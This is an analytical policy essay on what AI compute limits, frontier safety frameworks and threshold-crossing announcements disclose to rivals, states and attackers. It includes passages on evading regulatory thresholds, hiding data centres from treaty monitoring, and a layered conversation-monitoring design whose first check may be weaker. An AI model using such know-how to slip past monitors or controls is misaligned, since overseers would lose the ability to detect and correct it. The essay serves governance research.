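Bunching is also likely to be weaker among models than among chips. An H20 above the limit would have needed a licence that Nvidia might not get. A model above 10^25 can still be sold, but its developer must run evaluations, report incidents and meet security requirements. For a company competing at the frontier, the extra capability is probably worth much more than avoiding that work. A smaller developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^25 has a stronger reason to trim it, and would lose very little by doing so. Any bunching is therefore most likely to appear among mid-sized developers that sell in Europe.

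The Commission could test whether developers are avoiding the threshold more accurately than any outsider could. It receives notices about models above the threshold, and it can ask the developers of general-purpose models below it for technical documentation that includes their training compute. If it published only the total number of models in each compute range, the public could see the result and competitors would learn little about any one company. If a range held only three models, though, a well-informed competitor might guess which they were.

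Developers can also stay below a threshold without giving up much capability. Pistillo and Villalobos sort the legal loopholes into four categories: fine-tuning, reuse of existing models, expansion of existing models, and extra compute at inference. They recommend that regulators account for all four when calculating a model's compute. California's SB 53 partly closes the fine-tuning loophole by counting later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 total.

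Publishing this analysis probably helped legislators more than evaders. Developers already used all four techniques to save money or improve their products, so they learned only how the law treated each one, which their lawyers could have worked out. But closing the gaps would require developers to disclose more. A regulator that counts reused models needs to know which earlier model a new one came from, and many companies guard that more closely than total training FLOP.

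### Limits that other states must check

Several groups have proposed international agreements that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing such agreements, four of which specify compute thresholds. The strictest, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) suggests an initial ceiling of 10^25. Proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues would ban training above 10^27 and require licences from 10^25.

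None of these limits could be secret. Governments would have to know them to check each other's compliance, and so would inspectors, data-centre operators and every developer subject to the ban. Signatories would also have to reveal far more. Most proposals include on-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations, and states would declare their existing computing capacity on joining. In a treaty, this disclosure makes each side willing to hold back, although in a domestic law it would be an unwelcome leak to rivals.

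Designers can still limit what the inspectors see. Under some proposals, a developer would use cryptography to prove that a training run matched its declaration without revealing the data or the model. But Ansari finds that such methods and counters built into chips are among the least mature. He cites an estimate that governance mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. An agreement signed before then would depend more on people and cameras inside data centres, which would expose more commercial information.

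The choice of number decides how much has to be visible. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, largely because of their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of chillers as a hospital or hotel. The table shows how long a hidden site would need to reach each proposed limit, at 40% of the chips' peak 16-bit speed:

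| Limit | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP would still work if there were many small hidden sites, provided nobody could link them together. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, a site too small to recognise in satellite images could break the ban in a month. Active concealment makes sites harder to find, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their evidence comes from open research, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

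If a government insisted on a limit of 10^24 FLOP, its rivals might conclude that it could detect very small data centres. The evidence for this would be weak, as it was for Ellison's guess about 64-bit keys, because the government might be bluffing or might want the strictest ban it could get.

A treaty limit on training compute would probably have to fall over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must remain harmless. Methods for training one model across many small sites threaten the first condition, and better algorithms threaten the second. Each time the signatories lowered the limit because dangerous models could be trained with less compute, they would show everyone outside the agreement how much compute was now enough.

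## Capability levels in AI companies' safety frameworks

A capability threshold doesn't go out of date as algorithms improve, but it is harder to write than a compute limit because the company has to describe the danger in words. Three leading developers have done this in quite different ways, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025). OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three, but the company's *Path to Astra* (2026) still applied its wording to a new model that September.

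### The wording side by side

| Danger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological and chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical training in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: meaningful help to novices in creating known threats | Uplift level 1: help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm at severe scale |
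| New biological and chemical weapons | A model that could replace a scarce world-leading specialist on a well-funded team | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the full process for a biological threat without human help | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems unaided, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Uplift level 1: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale |
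| AI-accelerated research | Could replace all the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | High: like giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Acceleration level 1: has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation level 1: could do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |

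The companies also differ in how clearly they define the harm they are concerned about. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic describes new weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. Google DeepMind doesn't quantify "severe", so an outsider can't tell whether its threshold for weapons is stricter than OpenAI's.

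A company also needs a baseline to judge how much a model helps. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares its models with a world without generative AI. For new weapons, Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as models improve. If a company compared each model with the best one already on sale, a long run of small improvements might never count as meaningful help.

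The research thresholds contain the most numbers. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical definition requires progress five times as fast as in 2024. A company that tripled its pace could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting OpenAI's speed condition, though it might still meet OpenAI's other condition, a superhuman research agent.

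Anthropic's safety policy has no cyber threshold. The company says the policy covers only the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and that its usage policy deals with others. Hackers would be wrong to treat the missing threshold as permission, and competitors would be wrong to conclude that Anthropic wasn't testing its models' hacking skills.

### Which layers each company publishes

| Layer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
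|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Public, with numbers for AI research | Public, with numbers for AI research | Public, without numbers |
| Reason | Public | Public, with five criteria for choosing dangers | Public, in brief |
| Test | Not fixed in advance | General types public; pass marks absent from the framework | General types public; alert levels absent from the framework |
| Result | Promised in regular risk reports, with redactions | Promised for major releases, sometimes redacted or summarised | No general promise of publication; may go to governments |
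| Safeguard | Aims and main types public | Guidelines and examples public | Process and recommended security level public |

All three companies publish their capability thresholds and the reasons for them but say much less about how they test for them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, criticizes the framework for saying almost nothing about the evaluations and referring readers to the reports OpenAI publishes with its models. OpenAI does explain that its biological tests cover five stages of creating a threat and whether a model can use relevant tools. It also sets "indicative thresholds", scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level, but the framework does not give the scores.

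Google DeepMind similarly sets an "alert threshold" slightly below a critical level, to allow for progress a model might make before the next full assessment. If Google published both levels as scores on the same test, a competitor could use the gap to estimate how fast Google expected its models to improve, which it can't do from the wording of the critical level.

### What a competitor learns

A competitor would most like to know what is coming next, but the frameworks offer only loose forecasts. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in its framework that its systems would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm. This was a good forecast. OpenAI says that in February 2026 it first deployed a model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and that in September it placed another, Astra, at the Critical level. But the framework named no model or date, and a rival training similar models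 probably expected much the same.

One passage could even have misled a competitor into waiting too long for an early warning. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached a Critical level, so a competitor might have watched for a new version. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra, but it still quoted the 2025 definition. Eleven days later, it still described changes to the framework as future work.

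The frameworks reveal even less about what safeguards cost, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing being monitored. OpenAI also disclosed a two-week pause in some of its training. A competitor could use these figures to plan its own safeguards, whereas it could learn from the definition of Critical only that safeguards might be needed.

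Competitors learn something about the companies' strategies, because all three take other developers into account. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a highly capable model, it promises to delay its own if necessary, but only until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A rival can infer that catching up might end the delay. OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It would first have to confirm the facts and publicly acknowledge the change. It would also have to remain more protective than the other developer and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk.

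Competitors can learn from these promises that a delay at one company may depend on their own progress, which is more useful to them than a definition of a dangerous model. The promises don't specify exactly when either company would act. Anthropic calls its commitments "necessarily high-level" and says it may also pause in other circumstances.

### What a state learns about theft

A state that wants to steal a model can look up how well the company thinks it should protect the weights. Google DeepMind uses a scale from RAND, an American research organisation, on which level 1 is meant to stop amateurs and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The company recommends level 2+ for the weapons and cyber thresholds, level 3 for models that have substantially accelerated AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. The "+" adds measures against insiders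 and well-resourced non-state groups.

Google therefore considers a model that can automate AI research the most important to protect from theft. A foreign intelligence service could probably have guessed this, since such a model might help its owner build better ones. Google's reasoning for its cyber recommendation reveals more. It accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is very good at hacking, but thinks the benefits of higher security probably don't justify the harm to innovation, partly because defenders could also automate their work.

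A state cannot reliably infer Google's actual defences from level 2+. Google says its security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum, and it follows the aims of RAND's levels rather than their specific measures. A spy agency would still have to probe the systems to find out what protects them.

In May 2025, Anthropic published a narrower list of the attackers that its ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. Its policy then applied this standard to models above certain thresholds. According to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy, the revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, while the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than through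 theft.

Anthropic's published revision showed foreign intelligence services that its security standard did not promise to stop some insider attacks. It also showed the public that Anthropic had narrowed its promise, which allowed critics to challenge the change. The harm was probably modest, because a capable intelligence service already knows that insiders are hard to stop. The revision would have been more dangerous if it had named the weak controls.

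Anthropic now says the AI industry would probably need security roughly equal to RAND's level 4 for new weapons and automated research. It presents this as a recommendation that it cannot promise to follow alone. A state therefore learns what protection Anthropic considers adequate, but not whether Anthropic has it.

### How the wording changed

Anthropic specified its tests less exactly as it gained experience. Its 2023 policy set a three-month testing interval, a share of computing to spend on drawing out a model's abilities, and a sixfold safety buffer. The October 2024 version replaced the prescribed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic explained that fixed tests might miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early, and that its best tests changed too often for its board to approve each in advance.

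The original detail made failures easier to see because outsiders could compare them with specific promises, which would be harder under the later wording. Anthropic's page of policy updates (2026) still lists several failures from the policy's first year. One set of evaluations was three days late, some left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one area the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that none of these had created much risk.

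Anthropic also loosened its safeguards. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy ended that approach in February 2026. Anthropic said that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace, and that fixed lists of controls for future models had proved too rigid.

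Anthropic also made its threshold for AI research more exact over the same period. Version 3.0 left unclear whether the company meant a doubling in the progress of AI or in the productivity of its researchers, so in April it specified AI progress. In July it clarified that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they greatly sped up research but other obstacles kept overall progress steady, because the threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement.

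A competitor might take two revisions in five months as a sign that Anthropic expected to need the definition soon. That is plausible, but the reason Anthropic gave, that people had found ambiguities in the text, would also explain them. The company acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to make measurable.

In 2025, OpenAI simplified its framework by removing the lower two of its four risk levels, which had played no practical part in the work, according to the framework's change log. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* ties both remaining levels to specific commitments. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, arguing that it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm and often needed society-wide solutions. Goldman and Kahn (2025) put this change in the headline of *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Google still has an exploratory threshold for harmful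 manipulation, so OpenAI's decision did not reflect a consensus among developers.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a research category that has no High or Critical threshold, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The company publishes its concern but leaves the details to discussions with the US government. Readers cannot infer from the missing threshold that OpenAI would tolerate the use of its models to help develop these weapons.

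Google has added levels to its framework but has made them only slightly more precise. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, an entry in a database of AI governance documents, lists the original areas as autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions in Version 3.0 to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment. Version 3.1 added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe, but it did not quantify either term. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new tier and the stronger security standard but criticises the continued reliance on Google's internal judgement.

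The companies mostly cited immature science and rigid rules to explain why their tests or levels had become less detailed. They did not argue that attackers were exploiting the thresholds. In 2024, however, Anthropic said it had kept its description of its planned defences general to avoid compromising them.

### Capability, risk and outcome thresholds

A company could also describe its limit in terms of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, distinguishes capability thresholds from risk and outcome thresholds. A risk threshold sets the acceptable level of risk, usually by combining the probability of harm with its severity. An outcome threshold describes the event the company wants to prevent.

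In their GovAI paper on risk thresholds, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model. Risk thresholds address what people ultimately care about, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably.

The companies' wording mixes capabilities, risks and outcomes. Google's reference to "expected harm" combines a capability with a risk, because expected harm depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. OpenAI's figures for deaths and economic damage describe an outcome, and its High threshold describes the capability that might lead to it.

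Of the three, a risk threshold would disclose the most about what a company is willing to accept. A statement that the company tolerates one expected death a year would be more useful to a voter or a court than to a terrorist. It would also embarrass the company, which may help explain why companies prefer to write about capabilities. An outcome threshold usually discloses the least, since people already know that AI companies want to avoid an attack that kills thousands. A capability threshold is the most useful to competitors and attackers because it reveals more about how the company thinks such an attack could happen.

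Publishing all of them in numbers could reveal more than any one alone. Suppose a company accepts one expected death a year, worries about attacks that kill 1,000 people, and sets its capability threshold where a model raises an attempt's chance of success by one percentage point. If it set these figures consistently, a reader could work out how many serious attempts it expects:

Attempts per year = 1 ÷ (0.01 × 1,000) = 0.1

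That is one attempt every ten years, an estimate the company never published and that could have come from confidential intelligence. None of the three frameworks contains enough numbers for this calculation, and a reader would also have to assume that the company derived its thresholds from one another.

### Graded zones below a red line

In *Precursory Capabilities* (2025), Pistillo and Stix propose giving different readers different amounts of detail. They break a dangerous capability down into the abilities a model would probably need first, and sort these into zones by how close they are to a red line. A developer would report such an ability to a government AI safety institute as soon as internal tests found it, before releasing the model.

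The institute would protect the information more strictly as models approached the red line, and classify it if necessary. Institutes in different countries would also share what they knew, since a model developed in one country could cause harm in another. The proposal builds on a commitment AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit to share more detailed information with trusted bodies than with the public.

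Google's tracked levels go partway in this direction, because they identify some risks before a model reaches a critical level. But Google DeepMind says only that it aims to inform governments when a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under Pistillo and Stix's scheme, an institute would learn of the danger much earlier, with time to test the model or prepare a response.

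The scheme's main advantage is that an institute could check a company's tests without publishing their contents. But a detailed description of the steps towards a biological weapon would be more dangerous than a general threshold, and storing every developer's description in one institute would make it a tempting target. The public would also have to trust that the institute was willing to challenge the companies. The scheme therefore makes most sense for the tests and early results, while the threshold and the reason for it can stay public.

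### Could attackers use the thresholds as a guide?

The weapons thresholds give an attacker only a broad idea of where refusals begin. The attacker could learn more by trying requests on the model, though the company might notice.

The cyber definitions are more specific, but skilled hackers already look for unknown flaws in well-defended systems. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, a capable attacker would learn little from the wording. There seems to be no public case of an attacker using a framework's threshold to plan around its safeguards, although one might never become public.

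The tests are much more sensitive, partly because their questions and answers could contain dangerous information. Pass marks could also help someone judge how much assistance a model might give before its developer strengthened the safeguards. Secrecy also keeps the tests accurate, so a leaked test can lose its value even if no attacker reads it. OpenAI built an internal version of one cyber benchmark because it worried that the model might have seen the public version's problems or solutions during training, which would contaminate the results.

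Not all the sensitive material is in the tests. Some tests are public, including the two biological question sets that the Shanghai researchers adopted, and some descriptions of safeguards are more useful to an attacker than the threshold wording. For example, Anthropic explained in its 2024 plans that a small, cheap model might scan conversations first and pass suspicious ones to a stronger model. Someone trying to avoid detection would learn that the first check might be the weaker one, but not what it looked for.

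The same plans included fake model weights, which Anthropic would use to detect intruders. Disclosing this may help the defence, because a thief who has read the plans can't be sure whether a stolen file is real or whether touching it has already raised an alarm.

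## What is disclosed when a company says a threshold has been crossed

A published threshold describes something a company fears a model might do one day. When the company announces that it has crossed the threshold, it makes a dated claim about its own abilities. Competitors and investors would usually much rather have that claim than the description of the threshold. The most complete example is Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of AI progress.

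### Anthropic's research threshold in autumn 2026

From August 12 to October 29, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and a week later they published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

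METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is a composite of many benchmarks, which had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

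Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted by Brinsa, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Bostrom's term for this risk is a competitiveness hazard. Slowing rivals down could serve safety as well as profit, so an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted.

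METR also found that Anthropic had understated the acceleration in its August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR (2026) had already judged in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because a staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

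"Less than two" is true of both 1.97 and 1.2, so by using that phrase instead of the number, Anthropic kept competitors from learning the figure and the public from learning how close it was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

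Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. A US company must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, and investors can sue if it misleads them. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of Anthropic's S-1. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

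The policy allows this, because the threshold applies when Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling. The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the document that reports the model's test results) that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements can both be true, since the system card covers a single model and the later statement is about where the research is going. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

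### What competitors and investors could still infer

The redactions hid how Anthropic had become faster, but left a good deal about how much faster it was. The table combines the METR findings that Bot Mutiny, Zinner and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, describe with the statement in the S-1. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.)

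| Question | What anyone can read | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| How fast is it improving? | About twice the old rate, with wide uncertainty | Key intermediate measures |
| Why? | Mostly AI, by METR's guess; not faster growth in compute | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
| What could slow it down? | METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Details of the bottlenecks |
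| What comes next? | Anthropic says it has met its doubling threshold, partly because of what it expects from future models | Forecasts for future models |

The most useful disclosure for a competitor may be that compute growth did not cause the improvement in Anthropic's models. A rival that had noticed the improvement might have wondered whether Anthropic was just adding chips faster than before. It now knows that matching Anthropic's chip purchases would probably not be enough, and that it should look at how Anthropic's researchers use AI.

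METR also included unreleased models in its analysis. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at the public models could explain the recent improvement as a one-off jump, but that the internal models make this much harder to believe. Outsiders therefore learned that Anthropic had stronger models than it was selling, and roughly how high they scored on the composite measure, which they could not have found out by testing its products.

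The size of Anthropic's lead is much less clear. At 1.9 times the old rate, the company would have made 1.9 years' worth of progress in the year after October 2025, putting it about 11 months ahead of its old trend. METR's alternative estimates would put it anywhere from one month to 23 months ahead. A range that wide would hardly help a competitor set a release date. These figures also don't measure Anthropic's lead over other companies, which may have accelerated too.

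Some readers also drew conclusions from the redactions. Mowshowitz took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. This is partly reasonable, because METR described the missing evidence as the most informative. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it, so the evidence may be confusing rather than alarming.

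The interviews gave rivals a few practical details. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more ideas with AI assistance. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. A competing laboratory whose engineers use similar tools probably knew most of this already.

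Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the original filing as describing a business that depends on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that expects to lose to its rivals without it. For investors who accept that plan, crossing this safety threshold is partly good news, because the threshold measures how well the plan is working. Crossing it also signals costs, because Anthropic's policy then calls for recording critical development activity, using AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, and doing ambitious security research.

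A company selling shares has an incentive to appear to be making rapid progress, and its lawyers have an incentive to warn of every conceivable risk. Either incentive could explain the November 10 sentence, even if the company had little new evidence. METR's findings make the claim more believable than the filing alone would, but they also made it less surprising. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was describing colleagues' work, had already concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold. A competitor who had read the November 2 filing and the METR report would have changed its view very little on November 10, learning mainly that Anthropic's own forecasts supported the same conclusion.

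### How markets, rivals and governments reacted

Anthropic's shares were not yet trading on November 10, so the determination could not affect their price. They were trading by November 30, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay to its next model. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and said the delay was not a response to any particular incident.

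*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the news. Investors may have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be powerful, or may have been relieved that the company was being careful. One day's price is not enough to tell which.

Competitors learned more from the delay than from the S-1, including when a major training run would start, a date that Belfield notes developers may treat as commercially sensitive. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei might extend the delay if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Foreign intelligence services learned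 that the company wanted better protection for its weights before it trained the next model.

Amodei wanted other companies to slow down too. There is no public evidence that, by early December, any had slowed or sped up its plans because of the threshold or the delay. That is only weak evidence that none did, since a laboratory that had decided to copy Anthropic's methods would have no reason to announce it.

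British politicians reacted mostly by asking for more information. In *USA*, a parliamentary question and answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026), the opposition MP David Reed asked whether the government had talked to Washington about the delay. He referred to a pause in the model's "release", although Amodei had postponed its training. The minister, Chris Elmore, replied that the government was monitoring frontier models closely and that its AI Security Institute tested them before deployment.

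A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4. White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and accepted that withholding the evidence made them hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. In the United States, Mowshowitz endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company.

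The committee made these requests because METR could publish its conclusion and describe what was missing. If Anthropic had kept the whole assessment private, the committee would not have known what to ask for.

### Earlier declarations and "we cannot rule it out"

Companies have usually announced crossings tentatively. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because the model might have crossed its threshold for known biological and chemical weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model, but had not determined that the model had definitely crossed the threshold.

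OpenAI used similar reasoning two months later. It treated ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as High in biology, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Its September 2026 announcement about Astra took the same form at the Critical level for cyberattacks.

A simple example shows how much this wording blurs the signal. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is really over the line. The company's tests never clear a dangerous model, but they also fail to clear half of the safe ones. If the company then says it cannot rule out a crossing, the probability becomes:

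0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5) ≈ 46%

If the tests cleared all but 5% of safe models, the same statement would raise the probability that the model is dangerous to about 90%. Outsiders seldom know which kind of test the company used. A company with a weak test can publish the same statement as a company with a dangerous model, and the more cautious company may publish it first.

An announcement that a threshold has not been crossed is clearer than one that it has. In this example, a company that rules out a crossing has shown that its model is safe. The first time it fails to rule one out after a run of clean results is therefore fairly informative, because either the model or the tests have changed. After that, the company will normally treat the model's stronger successors the same way, so competitors no longer learn much from the label.

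The evidence a company publishes can reveal more than the statement that a threshold has been crossed. In the system card for Opus 4, Anthropic reported a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. A malicious reader could learn from this that the model was worth trying, at least if its safeguards failed, and a rival could compare the figure with its own test results.

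Anybody could use Opus 4 on the day of the announcement, so a competent rival could run a similar trial itself. By Shevlane and Dafoe's counterfactual test, that rival lost little time by not knowing Anthropic's result. The S-1 statement contained far less detail, but it concerned models that outsiders could not test and that Anthropic might not yet have built, so a competitor had fewer other ways to learn what it disclosed.

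### Knowing that something is possible

An announcement that omits the method can still be an idea hazard, because rivals learn from it that a method exists. Researchers often abandon hard projects because they can't tell whether they are close to an answer or looking for something that isn't there. Knowing that a method exists removes that doubt and some of the effort of searching.

For example, suppose a research programme would cost a rival $100 million and be worth $400 million if it succeeded. It breaks even at a 25% chance of success. If the rival thinks the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $20 million and it will probably spend the money on something else. If a credible announcement raises the estimate to 60%, the expected gain is $140 million, and the rival has a good reason to start even though it has learned nothing about how to do the work.

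An existence proof is most valuable to a rival that has the skill and the money but doubted it would succeed, much like the reader in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". A rival that already put its chances at 50% would have started anyway, though the proof can still help by persuading it not to give up.

OpenAI's o1 is a plausible example from AI. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that this model got better at hard problems when it spent longer reasoning, but hid its full reasoning and most details of its training. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well on several tests, and published its method. DeepSeek credited o1 in its R1 paper with introducing this approach. It is hard to know how much time the announcement saved DeepSeek, because DeepSeek had published an important part of its training method seven months before o1 appeared, and OpenAI later alleged that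 DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's declaration was probably a weaker existence proof than o1. The leading laboratories were already using AI to speed up their research, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI had been saying much the same thing as Anthropic. The declaration would have mattered more to those who had doubted the gains were real, such as a smaller developer or a government deciding whether to fund such work. Even they would have found most of what they needed in METR's estimate, without Anthropic saying it had crossed a threshold.

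### The cryptography statement of December 5

The existence-proof effect is stronger when few people expected the result. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, the companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government before publishing. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

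This was not a declaration under either company's safety framework, but it disclosed a capability in much the same way. Anyone with a strong model and some knowledge of cryptography now has a reason to point one at the other. The fact that two companies succeeded separately is especially encouraging to an imitator, because it suggests that the result did not depend on one laboratory's secret or a lucky guess. (They may have found different weaknesses.)

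The companies also narrowed an attacker's search by reassuring people. They said the newer US standards, designed to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. The Financial Times then reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. An attacker can rule out both, but defenders need the same information to know what they can safely switch to.

Publication had a clear benefit here because a bank or government office can move to the newer standards without knowing which of the old algorithms is weak. The companies could therefore tell defenders how to protect themselves without revealing the attack. Both companies moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027. Three days before the statement, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs, so an attentive adversary may already have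 suspected something.

Governments could also confirm the claim without repeating the details. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms now in use. Like the companies, the agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation helped the public take the warning seriously, but also assured rivals that the search was worth making.

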